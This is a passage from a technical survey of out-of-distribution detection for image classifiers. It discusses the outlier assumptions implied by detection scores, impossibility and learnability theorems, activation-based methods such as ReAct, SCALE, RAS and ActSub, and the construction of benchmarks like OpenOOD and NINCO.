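They treat other image detectors the same way. One detector adds an image's compressed length, in bits, to the base-2 logarithm of its density, which amounts to assuming that outliers compress well. The background Gaussian in the relative Mahalanobis score also serves as a model of p_out.

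The construction works for any score S for which high values indicate in-distribution inputs. If we set p_out ∝ p_in·e^(−S), the likelihood ratio p_in/p_out is proportional to e^S, so ranking inputs by S is optimal. If p_in·e^(−S) has no finite integral, we can first replace S with a bounded, strictly increasing function of S, which preserves the ranking.

A ranking is optimal for every out-distribution whose ratio p_out/p_in rises with the anomaly score, so it doesn't identify a single out-distribution. In the example, ranking by x is optimal both for uniform outliers and for outliers with density 1.5√x. A ranking may also work well for many out-distributions that don't meet this condition. Choosing a score therefore commits a designer to treating some kinds of outlier as more important to catch than others, but not to believing in one particular p_out.

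Class labels can make the ranking depend less on the outlier model. Suppose a classifier learns an additional class from artificial outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues compare two scores that an ideal classifier of this kind could provide. One minus the probability of the outlier class is the probability that x is ID, which is optimal if test outliers resemble the artificial ones. The highest probability among the known classes is

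P(ID | x) · max_k P(class k | x, ID),

which ranks an image as normal only if it looks ID and clearly belongs to one class. This score relies less on the artificial outliers, but it is no longer optimal when they are the right ones.

### Out-distributions that defeat a given score

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that for any score, even one computed from the exact in-distribution density, there are out-distributions on which a detector using it does no better than chance. The only condition is that the score discards some information, so that different inputs can receive the same value.

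The proof constructs such an out-distribution by keeping the distribution of the score unchanged and altering how inputs with the same score are distributed. OOD scores then exceed any threshold exactly as often as ID scores do, so the detection rate always equals the false-alarm rate.

Suppose the ID points follow a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, whose density depends only on distance from the origin. If we make OOD points by rotating each ID point about the origin onto the positive half of the first axis, the distances don't change, so the density score has an AUROC of 0.5. But a detector that checked whether a point was on that half-axis would flag every OOD point and almost never flag an ID point. Many more failures of this kind are possible when a detector reduces 2,048 activations to one number.

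*GradPCA* (2025) proves a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. For any detector and ID distribution, some distribution of OOD inputs makes the detector no better than guessing. One such distribution places all OOD inputs where the detector accepts. The detector then misses all of them, so it is wrong at least half the time when half of all inputs are OOD.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that every score trades detection power against some out-distributions for power against others. A likelihood ratio is optimal if the out-distribution it assumes is correct, but there are still others it can't detect. Unless the possible out-distributions are restricted, no score can be better than another against all of them.

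### High-density outliers and typicality tests

Research on density models of images made this question urgent. Zhang and colleagues recount that models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher densities to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Models trained on pictures of clothing did the same with handwritten digits, so in both cases flagging low-density images as outliers was worse than chance.

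Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, observe that a model's high-density region may not coincide with its typical set, the inputs whose log density is close to the average. A typicality test flags inputs outside this set, so it rejects unusually high densities as well as low ones. For a standard Gaussian in 2,048 dimensions, the typical set is a thin shell, and the test flags vectors whose squared length is far from 2,048 in either direction. It would flag the zero vector, which the Mahalanobis detector of Müller and Hein accepted.

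In Zhang and Wischik's example, OOD values follow a narrow Gaussian that lies inside the standard Gaussian of ID values. A typicality test that ranks inputs by |x² − 1| reaches an AUROC of about 0.78, compared with 0.06 for the density score and 0.94 for the likelihood ratio. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, however, it makes the same decisions as the density detector and catches almost none of the OOD inputs.

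A typicality test, like a density score, implies a model of outliers. Le Lan and Dinh's argument applies to it too, because in coordinates that make the ID distribution uniform, every input has exactly the average log density and the test flags nothing. The test also uses only the density, so it misses the outliers on the first axis of the two-dimensional Gaussian as well.

Zhang and colleagues think the CIFAR-10 and house-number distributions probably have disjoint supports, meaning that neither puts any probability where the other does. A perfect model would then assign zero density to every house number, so the failures would have to come from estimation error. They reject the idea that house numbers lie in a high-density region of the CIFAR-10 distribution, which would require the two distributions to overlap. With overlap, no detector could be perfect, and a wrong density model could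 outperform the right one. For example, if ID inputs have density 2x and outliers 4x³, the correct density gives an AUROC of 0.33, while a model that mistakes the ID density for 2(1 − x) gives 0.67.

Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding any Gaussian noise to either set of images makes its density positive everywhere. That undermines strict disjointness but doesn't explain the high densities. If an OOD image is 100 noise standard deviations away from the nearest ID image, noise gives it a density lower by a factor of about e^5000. The observed reversal must still come from estimation error, an effect of coordinates, or real overlap. Nobody knows the true density of natural images, so the dispute remains open. Disjoint supports are harder to defend for activations, because a network can map different images to the same vector.

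*GradPCA* proposes a way around the impossibility theorem when the ID and out-distributions have disjoint supports. A detector that flags everything outside the ID support is optimal for any such out-distribution, so the designer does not need to model p_out. This detector exists, but the designer must still find it from a finite sample.

### When ID data are enough to learn a detector

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) use learning theory to study this question in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They ask whether an algorithm trained only on ID data can succeed on every pair of ID and OOD distributions in a collection. An algorithm succeeds if, as the training set grows, its expected error approaches the lowest error of any detector in a given class, with a bound on the gap that holds for every pair. They ask the same question about AUROC.

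If the collection contains all pairs, the answer is no for any class that offers a real choice of detectors. For error rates, Fang and colleagues derive this from a necessary condition. Let R_in and R_out be a detector's error rates on ID and OOD inputs, and let α be the share of OOD inputs. Learning requires that, for every α,

min[(1 − α)R_in + αR_out] = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out,

where each minimum is over the detectors in the class. In other words, one detector must be able to do as well on both kinds of input as separate detectors could on each. Accepting everything makes R_in zero and flagging everything makes R_out zero, so the right-hand side is zero for a class that contains both. If the two distributions overlap, no single detector reaches zero, and the condition fails.

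Fang and colleagues prove that even with disjoint supports, detection remains unlearnable for many classes of detectors with a finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that detectors in the class can divide in every possible way, and in ordinary classification a finite one normally makes learning possible. For fully connected networks and disjoint supports, learning is possible if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images of a given size form a finite set, but there are 256^3072 possible images of CIFAR size, so this result gives no useful guarantee.

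Fang and colleagues restrict the pairs further to get their positive results. With finitely many possible ID distributions, learning to a low error rate is possible exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single detector in the class is close to optimal against all the out-distributions paired with it. They infer that designers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires a sample size, fixed in advance, that suffices for every pair in the collection. Non-uniform learnability lets the algorithm determine when to stop sampling, so the amount of data it needs can vary between distributions, with no upper limit. They don't restrict the class of detectors, so any set of inputs can be the accepted region. The table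 gives their results for inputs with at least two coordinates.

| Assumption about the pairs | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Only with a further condition, such as a known bound on the width of the ID support |
| Disjoint supports, and a known limit on how abruptly the ID or OOD density changes | Yes | Only with a further condition, such as a known bound on the width of the ID support |
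| Disjoint supports and a convex ID support | No | No |
| Disjoint supports, a convex ID support and an ID density | Yes | No, even with a known bound on the width |

The first row means disjointness alone isn't enough, even with the weaker definition. Suppose ID inputs fill the interval from 0 to 1 except for a tiny gap, and all OOD inputs fall in that gap. A finite sample leaves gaps between all its values, and the algorithm can't distinguish the real one from the rest. If it accepts inputs in these gaps, it may accept every OOD input. If it flags them, it will flag nearly every new ID input. Enough data would reveal a gap of any given width, but the real gap could always be narrower, so the algorithm can't determine when it has enough data.

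This problem is solved if the algorithm knows a distance τ such that no OOD input lies within τ of any ID input. It can then safely accept a ball of radius τ around each training point, and the balls cover more of the ID distribution as the sample grows. This is a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and a threshold of τ, so Garov and Chaudhuri in effect give conditions under which a detector like KNN is certain to work. Those conditions include an assumption about where OOD inputs fall, but none about the shape of the ID distribution.

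The guarantee can require a lot of data. If ID inputs are uniform in a 20-dimensional ball of radius 2τ, each training point covers at most 1/2^20 of the volume. Covering half the ball takes more than 500,000 points, and in 30 dimensions it takes more than 500 million.

A limit on how abruptly the density changes has a similar effect to a minimum distance, because it prevents large amounts of ID and OOD probability from lying close together. It is also one of the few assumptions under which theory supports near-OOD detection. Convexity helps because the ID support then contains every point between two ID inputs, so the algorithm can accept the smallest convex region containing the training data. But if nearly all the data lie on the edge of a disc, that region is a polygon that misses nearly all of the edge for any finite sample. Requiring the ID distribution to have a density excludes this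 case.

### Worst cases and real outliers

All the impossibility results rely on out-distributions chosen to defeat the detector. Outside security applications, OOD inputs come from new objects, patients or places, and nothing makes them fall where a detector fails. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, or because the samples are closer to an average case than to the worst case.

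The theorems therefore can't be used to predict how often a detector will fail. But detectors have also failed on inputs that nobody designed against them. The images of house numbers that density models ranked as more normal than CIFAR-10 images came from an ordinary dataset, and a covered camera would produce the kind of black images that the unnormalised Mahalanobis score tended to miss.

We also can't use the theorems to rank methods. Any informative score does worse than a random one on some out-distributions, so neither is better in all cases, but no engineer would choose the random score. Similarly, KNN and the Mahalanobis score each fail on some out-distributions, but knowing this doesn't help someone choose between them for detecting new dog breeds.

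Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing scores is useful in practice only for a specified family of out-distributions. Experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that the choice of family can matter more than the score's formula. They compared several methods that learn from a surrogate set of outlier images, including methods whose ideal scores differ, and found that the methods performed similarly when trained in exactly the same way.

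### Learned features as coordinates

A stronger objection to the coordinate argument is that training shapes activations, so they aren't arbitrary coordinates. Contrastive training even shapes them by comparing their directions, which KNN also uses. Le Lan and Dinh answer that the problem persists for a representation that contains only relevant information, with one meaningful variable per coordinate. Stretching each variable separately preserves its meaning but can still change how inputs rank by density.

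Training rules out only some transformations. The last layer computes the class scores as a linear function of the penultimate activations, so most nonlinear changes to those activations would alter the predictions. But a ResNet-50 for ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from 2,048 activations, which leaves at least 1,048 directions that don't affect the scores. Le Lan and Dinh's construction changes only one coordinate, so applying it along one of these directions could in principle impose any density ranking without changing any predictions.

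Even training a network so that its activations follow a standard Gaussian doesn't determine how density ranks the inputs. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, in two or more dimensions, an invertible transformation can exchange the densities of any two points while leaving the distribution unchanged. They map the data to a uniform distribution, swap the two points with a rotation about their midpoint that fades to zero farther out, and map the data back. The rotation preserves volume, so the uniform distribution stays uniform. An ID input and an outlier can therefore trade places while the representation remains Gaussian.

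These constructions prove that neither accurate classification nor a known distribution guarantees a useful density ranking. Trained networks may still have good coordinates, because the optimiser and the initial weights also influence the unused directions, possibly in a way that helps detection.

A designer can also reject the principle that coordinates shouldn't matter. If unfamiliar objects produce activations far from the training activations at some layer, the designer has a good reason to rank inputs by distance at that layer and not in a transformed version of it. But the designer can then no longer claim that the ranking is neutral, because it relies on an empirical assumption about how a network responds to inputs unlike its training data.

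## How unfamiliar inputs are assumed to activate a network

Training determines how a network responds to ID inputs but does little to constrain its response to unfamiliar ones. Researchers have therefore based their assumptions on patterns they observed in particular networks. Some expect OOD inputs to produce uncertain predictions, while others expect a few unusually large activations, short activation vectors, or vectors that gather near a single point. These expectations partly conflict, and the evidence for each depends on the network and the OOD data.

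### Uncertain predictions

Confidence and energy scores use the activations z only through the class scores, which the last layer computes as f = Wz + b. The most common confidence score is the classifier's highest class probability, and a low value indicates an OOD input. The energy score, written so that high values mean ID, is

log Σ_k exp(f_k),

where the sum runs over the classes. Adding the same number to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the energy score by that number.

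Both scores depend on the length of the activation vector. If b = 0, halving z halves every class score. Halving class scores of 4, 2 and 0, for example, lowers the highest probability from 87% to 67% and the energy score from 4.1 to 2.4. These detectors therefore work if OOD inputs produce weak activations or activations that match no class well.

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, tested this expectation on skin photographs and breast ultrasound images. They trained classifiers on images without artefacts and used 478 images with rulers or written annotations as OOD inputs. They also made a copy of each OOD image with the artefact covered by pixels from the same image. Comparing the two versions showed that an unfamiliar artefact can make the classifier more confident. One explanation they suggest is that the artefact resembles a pattern that the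 network associates with a diagnosis.

Across both datasets and two architectures, AUROCs were 49% to 56% for the highest class probability, 48% to 58% for the energy score, and 72% to 77% for the Mahalanobis score. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score type, because Anthony and Kamnitsas computed the Mahalanobis distance at an early layer, where such artefacts are easier to detect.

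ID inputs can also produce uncertain predictions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. Scores based on the classifier's output separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images of other classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The same scores did no better than chance at separating a set of striped textures from even ordinary ImageNet photographs. Using the highest class probability as the score gave an average FPR95 of 66.5% over 14 networks and three OOD datasets.

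Li and colleagues argue that these scores mix uncertainty about which known class an input belongs to with uncertainty about whether it belongs to any of them. Measuring uncertainty about the network's weights doesn't resolve this, because that uncertainty shrinks with more ID data, but OOD inputs don't become less common. When Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian last layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, its OOD detection became worse as the training set grew.

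### Spikes and short vectors

*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) traced overconfident predictions to unusually large activations. In an ImageNet ResNet-50, the average activation for ID images was nearly the same in every unit of the penultimate layer. For OOD images, the averages varied much more between units, and some were very high. Such large activations can raise a class score even if the rest of the activation vector doesn't fit the class.

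ReAct replaces each activation z_i with min(z_i, c) before computing the class scores. With c at the 90th percentile of ID activations, the energy score's average FPR95 on four OOD datasets fell from 58.4% to 31.4%, and classification accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Clipping at the 99th percentile gave an FPR95 of 44.6%, and clipping at the 65th gave 74.6%, which is worse than no clipping. Sun and colleagues selected the percentile using images of Gaussian noise, so they needed no real OOD images but assumed that noise could represent them.

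Their explanation uses explicit distributions. They model an ID activation as a rectified Gaussian, meaning a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ whose negative values become zero. For OOD activations, they replace the Gaussian with a skewed normal distribution that has a longer right tail. Clipping lowers the average ID activation by

σφ(a) − (c − μ)(1 − Φ(a)), where a = (c − μ)/σ,

and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of a standard Gaussian. With μ = 0.5 and c = 1, this reduction is 0.04 for σ = 0.5 and 0.20 for σ = 1. The averages before clipping are 0.54 and 0.70, and both become 0.50. Clipping thus removes the extra activation caused by a larger spread, and a longer right tail increases the effect. The energy score falls if the clipped units mostly have positive weights for the leading classes.

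The spikes don't appear in every network. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sorted each image's activations by size and averaged the values at each rank. The largest OOD activations were higher than the largest ID activations in an ImageNet ResNet-50, as ReAct assumes, but lower in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. This fits the smaller improvement Sun and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, where clipping reduced the energy score's FPR95 only from 35.6% to 32.9%.

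Several papers assume that OOD inputs produce shorter vectors. The 2022 KNN paper used this assumption to explain why normalisation helps. A short vector can still have spikes. For example, a vector of 2,048 activations has length 22.6 if they all equal 0.5, but only 19.0 if 20 of them equal 3 and the rest equal 0.3. However, Müller and Hein found that OOD vectors aren't shorter in general, so a detector that treats short vectors as OOD may fail on a new network.

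The assumed pattern also depends on whether activations are measured before or after pooling. A convolutional network computes each channel at many positions in the image, and a pooling layer then averages over the positions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that before pooling, ID images, rather than OOD images, produce a few very large responses, because each channel detects a pattern from the training data. This is compatible with ReAct, which uses the averages after pooling, because a few large responses can have the same average as many smaller ones. For example, responses of 4, 0, 0 and 0 have the same average as 1, 1, 1 and 1.

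Wan and colleagues divide each channel's maximum by its mean, square the ratio and average over channels. The two channels in the example would contribute 16 and 1. Combining this score with existing ones lowered FPR95 from the previous best of 15.1% to 7.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.7% to 29.9% on ImageNet. They chose each score's weight using blurred and otherwise corrupted ID images, which again stand in for OOD data.

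### Gathering near one point

Another assumption is that training barely moves OOD activations. In *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) observed that a randomly initialised network gives all inputs similar activations. Training moves ID activations away from this starting region, while OOD activations stay near a point F*, which they call the feature space singularity. They estimate F* by averaging the activations of uniform-noise images. The score is ‖z − F*‖, and unlike most distance scores, it flags inputs close to the reference point as OOD.

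Their explanation follows from gradient descent. Let g_m be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations of training input x_m. The activations of any input x then change at the rate

dz(x)/dt = −Σ_m Θ_t(x, x_m) g_m,

where Θ_t(x, x_m) is the product of two matrices of derivatives, which describe how the activations of x and x_m respond to small changes in the network's weights. If x responds to the weights much as the training inputs do, its activations move with theirs. If Θ_t is only a tenth as large for an OOD input, its activations move a tenth as far.

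In a network trained on celebrity faces, the images closest to F* were mostly not faces, those further away were low-quality faces, and the furthest were clear faces. This pattern conflicts with the KNN theorem's assumption of a uniform out-distribution, because activations that gather near one point have a sharply peaked density. It doesn't necessarily conflict with ReAct, because if all OOD images produce the same spikes, their activations can be close to each other. Sun and colleagues found skewed activations for noise images too.

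The explanation gives little reason to expect success with near-OOD inputs, since their activations should move with those of the training classes. It also doesn't establish how well distance from F* works alone. In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues used a weighted sum of distances from all layers and fitted the weights to validation images from both the ID and OOD datasets. They tuned the Mahalanobis score in the same way, so the comparison was fair, but neither result shows how well the scores would work without OOD data for tuning.

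### Scaling and replacing activations

Later methods edit the whole vector. SCALE multiplies every activation by e^r, where

r = Q/Q_p.

Here Q is the sum of all activations for an image, and Q_p is the sum of those above the image's own p-th percentile. Scaling helps if r tends to be larger for ID images, because their energy scores then rise more. In the theory behind SCALE, this difference follows from rectified Gaussian activations if their ratio of mean to standard deviation is higher for ID images. Guglielmo and Masana checked four standard combinations of network and dataset, and this condition failed in three.

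Negative activations cause a further problem. If no activation is negative, r is always at least 1. With p = 50, for example, activations of 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 give r = 6.5/5 = 1.3. Activations of 3, 2, −1 and −3.5 give r = 0.5/5 = 0.1. Replacing −3.5 with −4.5 makes r = −0.1, and SCALE then shrinks the vector instead of enlarging it. This matters in practice because only two of ten highly accurate ImageNet models listed by Guglielmo and Masana restrict their penultimate activations to non-negative values.

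The table gives AUROCs from their experiments with ImageNet classifiers. ASH-P sets all but the largest activations to zero, and ASH-S also multiplies the remaining ones by e^r. RAS (Ranked Activation Shift) is their own method. Only the ResNet-50 has non-negative activations.

| Network | Energy | SCALE | ASH-P | ASH-S | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.0% | 90.4% | 85.4% | 89.7% | 86.6% |
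| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.8% | 59.1% | 63.2% | 56.2% | 83.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 69.4% | 60.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 83.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 59.4% | 65.2% | 16.9% | 26.9% | 84.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.4% | 68.6% | 22.3% | 22.7% | 81.5% |

SCALE made the energy score worse on three of the four networks with negative activations, but better on ConvNeXt-B. Scaling alone can't explain the very low AUROCs of ASH-S, because ASH-P does no scaling and did about as badly or worse on the last three networks. Setting the smallest activations to zero removes all the negative ones, which probably contributes to the low AUROCs.

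RAS avoids both operations. It sorts each ID activation vector and averages over images to get a profile of the typical largest value, second-largest value, and so on. For a new input, it keeps each activation's rank but replaces its value with the profile's value at that rank. With a profile of 2, 1 and 0, the activations 0.3, 5 and 0.9 become 0, 2 and 1. The last layer then computes the class scores as usual.

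Guglielmo and Masana write that RAS needs "no assumptions about the sign or distribution of the penultimate layer activations", and it can run on any activations without fitting a named distribution. But RAS gives every input the same set of values, so the score depends only on the rank order of the units. Multiplying all activations by 100 does not change the score. RAS therefore assumes that the sizes of the activations do more harm than good in detection. It also assumes that one profile suits all ID classes, and that the order of the activations fits the class weights better for ID inputs than for OOD ones.

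The sizes are sometimes useful. With a CIFAR-10 network, RAS lowered the energy score's AUROC by 3.0 points for house numbers and 2.0 points for handwritten digits. On ImageNet it raised the average AUROC by 2.9 points, even though the gap between the mean ID and OOD energy scores shrank from 4.9 to 4.4. Detection improved because the scores varied less, with the standard deviation falling from 4.4 to 3.1 for ID images and from 2.5 to 1.9 for OOD images.

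Guglielmo and Masana also tested the two halves of the method separately on ImageNet. Lowering only the values above the profile improved the average AUROC by 2.0 points, and raising only the values below it gave an improvement of 2.2 points. So large spikes can't be the only source of error, even in the network where ReAct works best.

### Directions the classifier uses or ignores

Instead of changing individual activations, a designer can choose which directions in the activation space to use. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do this with a singular value decomposition of the last layer's weight matrix,

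W = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in activation space, and the singular values on the diagonal of Σ measure how strongly each direction affects the class scores. The method, ActSub, divides the directions into a group that substantially affects the scores and a group that has little or no effect. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, the second group includes the 1,048 or more directions that have no effect. ActSub sets the boundary so that the components of a training activation in the two groups have similar lengths on average.

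Zöngür and colleagues expect the ignored directions to be informative because training does not directly push the network to align them with the known classes. In the directions that the classifier uses, even OOD inputs may resemble a class. Zöngür and colleagues use cosine similarity to compare the ignored part of each vector with the same part of the vectors from stored training images. For the directions the classifier uses, they apply SCALE and compute the energy score. The table gives their average AUROCs for an ImageNet ResNet-50.

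| Score | Directions | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Used | 70.2% | 76.3% |
| Cosine similarity | All | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| Cosine similarity | Ignored | 67.5% | 92.7% |
| Energy after SCALE | All | 81.4% | 96.5% |
| Energy after SCALE | Used | 84.9% | 93.6% |
| ActSub (both parts) | Ignored and used | 84.2% | 97.0% |

For far-OOD images, cosine similarity worked best in the directions the classifier ignores. For near-OOD images, the energy score improved when it was restricted to the directions the classifier uses, but cosine similarity worked best with the whole vector. Which directions help therefore depends on both the kind of OOD input and the score, and the energy score's improvement doesn't mean that near-OOD inputs generally differ from ID inputs only in the used directions.

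The ignored directions include one along which ID activations vary strongly, the direction that raises all class scores equally. Moving along it has no effect on the class probabilities, but a method that selects directions by low variance leaves it out. When Zöngür and colleagues used the directions of lowest variance instead of the ignored ones, the far-OOD AUROC of cosine similarity was 71.6%. Adding this direction increased the AUROC to 90.6%.

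The pattern also depends on the network. In a MobileNetV2, cosine similarity in the ignored directions had an AUROC of 96.4% on textures but only 64.8% on photographs of places. ActSub combines the two scores to cover both kinds of OOD input, with a weight tuned on validation data.

### What an oracle can and can't detect

Li and colleagues measured how much detection performance is lost when the OOD inputs are not known in advance. They used two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist as OOD data. For each pair of model and OOD dataset, they trained an oracle, a linear classifier that learns to separate ID from OOD activations using labelled examples of both, which a real detector lacks when the OOD data are unknown. They tested each oracle on held-out images.

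Even the oracle couldn't fully separate ID from OOD images on the harder datasets. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining error (1 minus the oracle's AUROC) to OOD images whose activations are indistinguishable from those of ID images, so they call it irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was still above 5% for the largest network they tested, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data with DINOv2.

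Unfamiliar inputs can produce activations similar to those of familiar ones. A ResNet-18 trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10 classified these with 95% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537 when dogs were the OOD inputs. A network doesn't need the features that distinguish cats from dogs to tell cats from airplanes and trucks. A plot of the activations along their first two principal components showed the dogs almost entirely among the cats.

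A second experiment examined information that is present in the activations but hard to use. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis to ID and OOD activations together and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the vision transformers, nearly closed the gap to the oracle. The ordinary Mahalanobis score performed worse because it also included many directions that didn't help separate these OOD images from ID images.

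The selected directions did not transfer to other OOD data. For one vision transformer, the 32 components chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist clearly worse. Methods that choose or reweight directions using ID data alone did not close the gap. For the vision transformers, the relative Mahalanobis score was little or no better than the plain Mahalanobis score.

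Fitting the ID data more closely can even worsen OOD detection. Li and colleagues started with the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score of a ResNet-50 and gradually replaced its covariance with the identity matrix. The model's fit to the ID data became worse, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily.

A wrong density model can outperform the correct one when ID and OOD inputs overlap, as in the earlier example with densities 2x and 4x³. In a similar example of theirs, ID and OOD values follow Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means of 0 and 2, respectively. The correct ID density gives an AUROC of 0.86, while a model whose mean is far below zero reaches the optimal 0.92. If the OOD mean were −2, the same wrong model would do far worse than chance.

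Training with outliers didn't solve the problem in general. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an additional OOD class. The network recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are more similar to porcupines. In another experiment, training a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about a set of outlier images improved detection on most datasets but not on handwritten digits. This training also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the known classes.

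### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues conclude that detectors based on a supervised classifier are "answering the wrong questions". Activation-based detectors measure whether an input's activations are far from those of the training data, and output-based detectors measure whether the classifier is uncertain. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. The distinction is correct, but their experiments don't prove that all of the resulting errors are unavoidable.

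The oracle's error isn't a strict lower limit, because the oracle is linear and a nonlinear one might find differences it missed. Li and colleagues describe the oracle as a proxy for the best possible detector. In Zhang and Wischik's example of a narrow Gaussian inside a wider one, no linear classifier can do better than an AUROC of 0.5, while the likelihood ratio reaches 0.94. Similarly, two groups that overlap in a plot of two principal components may be separate in some of the other 510 directions of a ResNet-18's activations.

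Information missing from the penultimate layer may also exist in other layers. Anthony and Kamnitsas used early layers to detect many of the rulers and annotations that barely affected the classifier's confidence. Early layers probably help less with dogs and cats, because the difference between them isn't a simple visual artefact.

Different training can also preserve more information. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of the highest class probability was 77.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 56.2% for the large DINOv2 transformer, so a classifier trained on three classes is a poor guide to what a network with broader training retains. But some of the gain may come from having seen the supposedly unknown classes during pretraining. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K, and Li and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting these images, with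 almost no difference in ImageNet accuracy.

Better training can't as easily fix the failure of selected directions to transfer, because even if a network preserved every relevant difference, a designer would still have to decide how much each one should count. ID data and the classifier's weights can help guide this choice, since ActSub, which uses both, improved on SCALE for near-OOD and far-OOD images. But ActSub's two parts work better on different kinds of OOD input, and the ID data don't determine how to balance them.

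Li and colleagues recommend that new methods estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on p_out, so estimating it still requires an assumption about OOD inputs. Their experiment with an additional class succeeded only when the training outliers resembled the later ones. A detector that measures distance or uncertainty can still be useful when OOD inputs are distant or produce uncertain predictions, but this has to be tested for each network and each kind of input.

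## What benchmarks can show about assumption-free claims

Readers can tell from a detector's formula, without a benchmark, whether it fits a named distribution to the activations. But researchers often use benchmark results to support the stronger claim that their method works however the activations are distributed. A high score is ambiguous evidence for this claim, because a detector whose assumptions happen to hold for the tested networks and images can score as well as one that doesn't need those assumptions. Telling the two apart requires varying the networks and images and knowing how the benchmark's designers chose them.

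### How OpenOOD and NINCO are built

Version 1.5 of OpenOOD, by Zhang and colleagues, covers nearly 40 methods and four ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200, which has 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each ID dataset has a near-OOD and a far-OOD group. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show specific objects. The far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the larger Tiny Images collection, so a detector can't separate them by image source alone.

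ImageNet's classes are too varied for this kind of grouping, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD datasets for ImageNet by how well existing detectors did on them. The near group contains NINCO and SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K. The far group contains iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. "Near" therefore means hard for the detectors available in 2023, and a new kind of score may do poorly on different images.

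OOD test sets often contain ID objects by mistake. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports that in some of the test sets commonly used with ImageNet, more than half the images contain objects from ImageNet classes.

Suppose half of an OOD test set is really ID, and a perfect detector scores these images like any other ID images. Its AUROC is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and its FPR95 is 47.5%, because it correctly accepts 95% of the mislabelled half. A second detector that responds to the style of the photographs, and not the objects in them, could have a higher AUROC than the perfect detector, for example 0.85 on both halves.

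NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) avoids this problem. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and its designers inspected each image to confirm that it shows no ImageNet object. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a second manually curated set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes. It also describes ImageNet-O, whose images consistently lead classifiers to make confident mistakes. Such a set puts confidence scores at a disadvantage even if its labels are clean.

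Müller and Hein note that most OOD datasets in OpenOOD contain some ID images, so they report NINCO results separately. Averaged over 44 networks, normalisation lowered the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 by 10.9 points on NINCO and by 7.6 points across all five datasets. The ID images may have reduced the measured improvement on the other datasets, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

NINCO includes 17 "unit tests", each a set of simple synthetic images such as black pictures, single colours or noise. A detector fails a test if it accepts at least 10% of the images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. Müller and Hein found that the plain Mahalanobis score failed 5 of the 17 tests with a ConvNeXtV2 network and 14 with a vision transformer trained on images and text. It failed none with normalised activations. Passing the tests is little evidence that a detector will reject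 photographs of new dog breeds, but a failure reveals a weakness that an average result on photographs can hide.

### An average is a model of outliers

Papers usually summarise a detector by its average over several OOD datasets. This average has an exact interpretation. Let F(z) be the share of ID inputs that the detector ranks as more normal than z. Ignoring ties, the AUROC against an out-distribution p_out is

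AUROC = ∫ p_out(z) F(z) dz.

If p_out is a mixture that takes a share w of its inputs from a far-OOD distribution and the rest from a near-OOD one, the integral splits into

AUROC = (1 − w) · AUROC_near + w · AUROC_far.

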